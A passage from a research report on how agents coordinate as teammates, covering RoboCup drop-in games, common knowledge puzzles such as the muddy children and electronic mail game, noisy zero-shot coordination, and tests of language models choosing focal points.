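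This is valuable evidence that ad hoc teamwork is possible outside a simulator, where robots fall over and lose sight of the ball. But the players started with a good deal in common. *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges* (MacAlpine and Stone, 2017) reports that the organisers gave them a standard protocol for communicating during games. They also knew the rules of football and which goal to attack.

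The Standard Platform League provides little evidence on whether agents can adapt to teammates with different senses, because all its teams used the same model of robot. Two robots could still have different estimates of where the ball was, since they stood in different places and ran different vision software. But each robot's owners knew what hardware its teammates had, so they didn't have to allow for a teammate without a camera.

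Robots in RoboCup's Humanoid League differ in build. The league introduced drop-in games in 2017, according to *Advanced Soccer Skills and Team Play of RoboCup 2017 TeenSize Winner NimbRo* (2018). In the 2022 contest for adult-sized robots, the winner collected 22 points and the runner-up 5.5, according to *RoboCup 2022 AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2023). *RoboCup 2023 Humanoid AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2024) reports that a year later, robots from the same institution played four drop-in games with a combined score of 26–0 and scored all 26 goals themselves.

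Scoring every goal doesn't show that a robot is an excellent teammate, because it may hardly need teammates. Those robots also won the main tournament in both years, so their drop-in results could simply reflect how well they walk and kick. Other leagues show the same tendency. MacAlpine and Stone compared teams' rankings in regular and drop-in games in three leagues and found correlations of 0.58, 0.79 and 0.73. Squaring these suggests that ordinary footballing skill accounts for between a third and three fifths of the variation in drop-in rankings. The rest could come from teamwork or luck, since teams of physical robots play few games.

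Genter and colleagues' competition dealt with part of this problem by having human judges rate each robot as a teammate, so that a good pass could count even if nobody scored from it. But judges who see a robot pass to a well-placed player can't easily tell whether it took account of what that player could see. To test that, organisers could give some robots a narrower field of view or no microphone, and check whether their teammates played differently.

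## How much teammates must already agree on about the task

The language models in the bomb game couldn't see everything their teammates saw, but each had a correct list of what the others could see, hear and send. Most research on teamwork similarly assumes that teammates may have different information about the state of the task, but that its rules, including who can observe what, are common knowledge. When Alice removes the barrier, she relies on Bob being able to see and knowing the penalty for a wrong answer. Real teammates can be wrong about these things or unsure whether the others know them.

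### What an announcement adds

Common knowledge is much stronger than everyone knowing the same fact. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) illustrates the difference with a puzzle about children who have been playing in the mud. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. If exactly two foreheads are muddy, every child can see at least one of them, so they all know that somebody is muddy. Their father then announces, "At least one of you has mud on your head," and repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that their own forehead is muddy.

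Everyone answers no to the first question. Each muddy child then reasons that the other would have said yes after seeing no mud, so both say yes to the second question. Without the announcement, they would have answered no forever, because each muddy child would have thought the other might see no mud. Making the announcement to each child privately would not have helped.

Halpern and Moses write Eφ for "everyone knows φ", E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. Common knowledge requires every level:

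Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and so on without end

When k children are muddy, the group starts with k − 1 levels of knowledge that somebody is muddy (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), but needs k levels to solve the puzzle. A public announcement that somebody is muddy provides all the levels at once.

Messages that may get lost can never create common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses credit to Jim Gray, two generals camp on opposite hills. They win if both attack at the same time, and a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. If General A proposes an attack at dawn and the message arrives, B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows. If B's confirmation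 arrives, A knows that B knows, but B can't be sure of that. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge about what the other general knows.

The proof that the two generals can never be certain of attacking together works by removing messages. Suppose some plan succeeds after k + 1 deliveries. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general may ever attack alone, the other must attack even if the message doesn't arrive. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and k deliveries are enough. Repeating the argument removes every message, but then B would never have heard of the plan and could not follow it.

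### The electronic mail game

The generals demand certainty, which is a strong requirement, but *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that coordination can fail even when players only want the best average result. *Rubinstein's Proof* (Vanderschraaf and Sillari, 2022) works through the argument with numbers. Lizzi and Joanna each choose A or B. Both should choose A in state A, which has probability 0.51, and B in state B, which has probability 0.49. Each earns 2 if both make the right choice. A player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 4 in either state. In state B, a player who chooses A always gets 0.

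Only Lizzi learns the state. If it is the B state, her computer automatically emails Joanna's, which automatically confirms. Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on, until the system loses a message. It loses each one with probability ε. The players see only how many messages their own computer has sent. With ε = 0.01, they would reason as follows:

1. If Lizzi's computer has sent nothing, she knows it is the A state and chooses A.
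2. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either it is the A state (probability 0.51) or the first email went missing (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). The A state is about 99% likely, so Joanna chooses A.
3. If Lizzi's computer has sent one email, she knows it is the B state but has no confirmation. Either her email went missing (probability 0.01) or Joanna's reply did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The chance that hers did is 0.01/0.0199 ≈ 0.503, and in that case Joanna chooses A. Choosing B is therefore worth at most 0.503 × (−4) + 0.497 × 2 ≈ −1.02 to Lizzi. Choosing A is worth 0, so she chooses A.
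4. If Joanna's computer has sent one email, she faces the same calculation about Lizzi and also chooses A.

The same step applies to two emails, three emails and every higher number. The player whose last message got no answer always thinks it slightly more likely that this message went missing than that the reply did:

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε) > ½

A more reliable system doesn't help, because this probability stays above one half however small ε is. With a 1% loss rate, the computers exchange about 100 emails on average in the B state, but the players still choose A. Each player's average payoff is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, when it could have been nearly 2. In *Faulty Communication* (2000), Morris found that the result also holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

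### Why teammates with a shared reward do better

Lizzi and Joanna are not a team in this report's sense. If Lizzi chooses B alone, she loses 4 and Joanna loses nothing, so Lizzi protects herself. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) shows that the argument depends on this conflict of interest and on the players being unable to commit to a plan in advance.

Suppose instead that both lose 4 whenever their choices differ. Their plan is that Lizzi chooses B whenever it is the B state, and Joanna chooses B if she has received at least one email. When Lizzi gets no confirmation, choosing B is still worth about −1.02. But choosing A is now worth 0.497 × (−4) ≈ −1.99, because Joanna may have received the email and be about to choose B. Lizzi therefore keeps to the plan, and the team averages

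0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × (0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4) ≈ 1.97

Always choosing A is still a plan that neither player can improve by changing their own choices alone, so strangers still have to pick the same plan. But one plan is worth 1.97 and the other 1.02, so they can tell from the rules which is better. Alice and Bob couldn't do this because their two codes were equally good.

Players with conflicting interests can also coordinate without full common knowledge. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced a weaker condition, common p-belief. For a fact to be common p-belief, each player must give it a probability of p or more, must be equally confident that all the players do this, and so on without end. Morris and Shin explain that in a finite game, a plan that is strictly best for each player when the payoffs are common knowledge remains so when they are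 common p-belief, for some p below 1.

In the original email game, Lizzi gains from choosing B if she is more than two thirds sure that Joanna will. The players never become this confident in a long exchange of confirmations, because whoever is waiting for a reply thinks that the last message probably went missing. If Lizzi instead sends a single email with no confirmations, she is 99% sure that it arrived, and Joanna is certain of the state once she reads it. The B state is then common 0.99-belief, so both can choose B.

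Morris and Shin also describe a case where a high p is not enough. Two friends choose where to go on a long street, with an open-air bar at point 0 and a restaurant at point 1. They want to meet at the bar if it is dry and at the restaurant if it is wet. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong with probability ε. Because they can choose any point on the street, each moves slightly towards where the other might mistakenly go. The only stable outcome is that they ignore the weather and always meet at the same spot, however accurate the forecast is.

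This result also depends on a conflict of interest. In Morris and Shin's payoffs, each friend gains when the *other* stands nearer the right end of the street, but gains nothing directly from standing there. If the friends instead tried to maximise the sum of their payoffs, they would earn 1 − 3ε in total by each choosing the bar or the restaurant according to their own information, and 0 from any fixed meeting place. So a team with a shared reward can tolerate some doubt about whether a message arrived or a forecast was right. But these calculations assume that both friends know the payoffs, the probabilities and how the messages work.

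### When each agent has its own version of the task

Agents trained by reinforcement learning usually get their knowledge of the task from a simulator. Researchers who test how agents coordinate with unfamiliar teammates normally train them all on the same simulator. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that companies that don't know each other would find this hard to arrange. For example, rescue robots from several manufacturers might each have a slightly different model of the disaster site and of one another's sensors.

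In one version of the problem, the true task E* is drawn from a set of possible tasks 𝓔. Two agents have to work together in E*, but each agent i sees only an imperfect copy Eᵢ, drawn from a noise model Pᵢ(Eᵢ | E*). They don't know each other's copies, but the distribution of true tasks and the noise models are common knowledge.

Anwar and colleagues turn this into an ordinary Dec-POMDP by treating the true task as part of the hidden state:

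- The new state is the pair (s, E*), where s is the state within the task. E* stays the same throughout.
- Agent i observes (oᵢ, Eᵢ), its usual observation together with its own copy of the task.
- Transitions and rewards follow the rules of E*.

Uncertainty about the rules thus becomes uncertainty about the state, which existing methods can handle. An agent can update its belief about E* as it plays, just as it would a belief about a hidden card. But the problem gets larger, because the policy now has to cover every possible task and every copy of it.

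One test of the idea used a game with three levers. Each lever's true reward comes from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. Two agents receive the reward if they pull the same lever and lose 2 if they don't. Each agent sees the rewards with added noise. The noise's standard deviation, σ, varies between agents from 0 to 5. An agent with σ = 5 should put little trust in what it sees. If it sees a reward of 10 for a lever, its best estimate of the true reward is 5 + 4/(4 + 25) × 5 ≈ 5.7.

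Two agents with perfect copies would both choose the best lever and average about 6.7. Two who choose at random would match a third of the time and average ⅓ × 5 − ⅔ × 2 ≈ 0.33. In a single round, an agent with a good copy cannot pass on what it knows. The repeated version has 16 rounds, and the agents see each other's previous choice, so the worse-informed one can repeat what the other chose. Even if it starts by choosing at random, the pair would average about 101 points in total, compared with 107 for two agents with perfect copies.

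Agents trained by ordinary self-play did well when paired with themselves but generally badly when paired with other agents. Anwar and colleagues then used other-play on the enlarged problem, with σ fixed during training. This helped, but pairs with different noise levels did only as well as if both agents had the noisier copy, and some pairs still disagreed in the last round. When σ varied during training, agents learned to use the better copy. A pair with σ = 0 and σ = 5 scored about as well as a pair with two perfect copies, and nearly all pairs agreed by the end. As expected, varying σ made little difference in the single-round game.

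In another of their tests, two agents on either side of a barrier earn points by standing on matching squares and guessing each other's secret token, which they can read only if the other is in view. Squares farther from the barrier are worth more, so the agents should move as far back as they can while the shorter-sighted one can still see its partner. Each knows its own range of vision but receives a report of its partner's that is right only half the time and otherwise off by one or two columns. Agents trained with partners of varying ranges again worked together better than agents trained with a fixed range.

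### The noise model is still shared

The reduction replaces common knowledge of the task with common knowledge of how each agent's copy of it can be wrong. In the lever game, the agents know both values of σ, so they know whose copy to trust. If they didn't, both might lead or both might follow. A designer can add a probability distribution over noise models, as Anwar and colleagues did when they varied σ, but then the agents have to share that distribution, and the same is true of any further level the designer adds.

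Agents in the repeated lever game still coordinated well when each had a wrong value for its partner's σ, with errors of standard deviation 0.5 or 2. Agents that trained with all levels of reward equally likely also did about as well as agents that trained with the true distribution. So agents can coordinate even when their shared assumptions are somewhat wrong, at least in a small game where they can watch each other for 16 rounds.

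Sharing the training method seems to matter more. When only one agent had trained with varied noise, the pair did little better than if neither had. Adding players also lowered the success rate, even when the players were perfect copies. Anwar and colleagues couldn't train more than five players in the repeated game, and they call their investigations preliminary.

Training agents on many tasks may make them less dependent on a new task exactly matching one they practiced. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) built programs that generate billions of solvable coordination tasks. Agents trained on a single task failed on very similar ones, while agents trained on many tasks worked better with real people than agents trained with competing methods. This is encouraging for robots whose maps are slightly wrong, but the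 study didn't test teammates whose maps are wrong in different ways.

### Whether teammates share names for things

Two people can agree on every rule of a task and still lack common names for the options, which people often rely on to coordinate. Hu and colleagues (2020) give the example of two friends who lose each other in New York and have to guess where to meet. They can succeed by choosing a famous landmark, but only because both know which landmarks are famous. Economists call such an obvious choice a focal point, or a Schelling point after Thomas Schelling. Hu and colleagues describe zero-shot coordination as the same problem without any such shared context.

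Treutlein and colleagues formalized zero-shot coordination as the label-free coordination problem. Because other-play can leave several incompatible policies tied for best, they added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the resulting method is optimal for this problem. They then argued that this result counts against their definition, because zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary choices and the method requires everyone to adopt the same arbitrary tie-breaking rule. They concluded that the label-free problem doesn't capture what researchers want, and proposed an informal alternative as a starting point.

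Language models do have names for things, since they read a description of the task. Hayler and colleagues found that these names can mislead the models in the version of the cat-and-dog game where Alice can turn on one light or leave it off. Some programs written by language models put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", and so matched "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which gave the opposite code. The animals' alphabetical order also depends on the language, because in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

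Renaming the signals as a red light and a blue light, or translating the whole description into German, changed how the models played even though the rewards stayed the same. With the coloured lights, GPT models removed the barrier more often and some smaller models removed it less often. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the barrier about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. It apparently assumed that a copy would find the same code natural, but it had no consistent code itself.

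### Choosing the same word

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested whether language models can find a focal point when they know different things about each other. In July 2026, they reported on a game in which two copies of a model each play a person with a particular job. Without communicating, they have to choose the same word from a list of four. A tailor and a surgeon, for example, choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on who knows whose job:

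| Who knows what | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | Stitches | It is related to both jobs |
| Only the tailor knows the other's job | Scalpel | The surgeon's job is the only one that both know |
| Neither knows the other's job | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either job |

The researchers tested 14 models on ten pairs of jobs, for a total of 1,260 games. They used three kinds of prompt, which asked the model to answer straight away, reason step by step, or consider what the other player knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. When only one player knew the other's job, most models chose it in about 20% to 30% of games. When neither knew, most models chose it in 10% to 30% of games with the prompt about the other player's knowledge, and almost always failed with the other two prompts. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro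 struggled without that prompt when neither player knew the other's job.

Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word one time in 16. When only one player knew the other's job, most failures came from the player who knew more. The tailor would choose "fabric" or "stitches", although the surgeon did not know that a tailor was playing. When neither knew the other's job, models often chose the word for their own job as if the other player knew what that job was.

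Each model played only ten games per condition and prompt, so a score of 20% means two successes. Most of the 14 models were also small, with between 1 and 31 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The expected answer is also debatable when neither player knows the other's job. "Bicycle" is the odd one out, but "stitches" also stands out because it is the only word connected to two others.

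Rocca and colleagues intended both players to have common knowledge of who knows what, and the prompts mostly achieve this. The tailor is told that the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's job but does know that the tailor knows the surgeon's. The surgeon is told that the other player knows the surgeon's job, but not that this player is aware that the surgeon doesn't know theirs. A careful surgeon might therefore worry that the tailor will choose "stitches". This gap can't explain most of the failures, since the tailor usually made the mistake, but it shows how easily a designer can leave out a level of knowledge about what others know.

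### What each view takes for granted

The four views of teamwork require teammates to share different things before they start.

| View | What teammates need to share | What they can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a plan beforehand | The policies and the model of the task | Only what each agent will observe |
| Use signals a stranger can read | The task and the training method | The policies that training will produce |
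| Infer what a teammate knows | Nothing, if one agent's set of possible teammates includes the real one | What the teammate knows about the agent |
| Form a code during the task | A way to see how each signal turned out, and who adapts to whom | What the signals mean |

Halpern and Moses, citing Clark and Marshall, explain that a group can have common knowledge because its members belong to the same community. All licensed drivers, for example, know what a red light means. Prior agreement relies on this kind of common knowledge, since agents can calculate the coordinator's belief separately only if they all start from the same model. Off-belief learning relies on it too, because firms have to choose the same starting policy and temperature. It requires less once play begins. Bob only has to recognise the animal in front of him and want the team to win, though Alice still has to know that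 he can see.

The other way is to be present together when something happens, as the children were when their father spoke. Alice teaches Bob her code this way when she flashes a light while removing the barrier, because she knows that he has seen both. If he learned the code from a private report of his score instead, she couldn't be sure that he had received the report. She could still use the code if she thought it likely enough that he had, because they share a reward and a mistake would reduce hers no more than his.

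Inference requires the least from the teammate, who may not even know that anyone is trying to understand them. It requires more from the agent, which needs to know both what the teammate can observe and how they tend to behave. For example, a robot that walks past a warm wall may have judged the heat unimportant, or it may have no heat sensor. If it has no sensor and the agent hasn't considered that possibility, the agent will draw the wrong conclusion about the wall.
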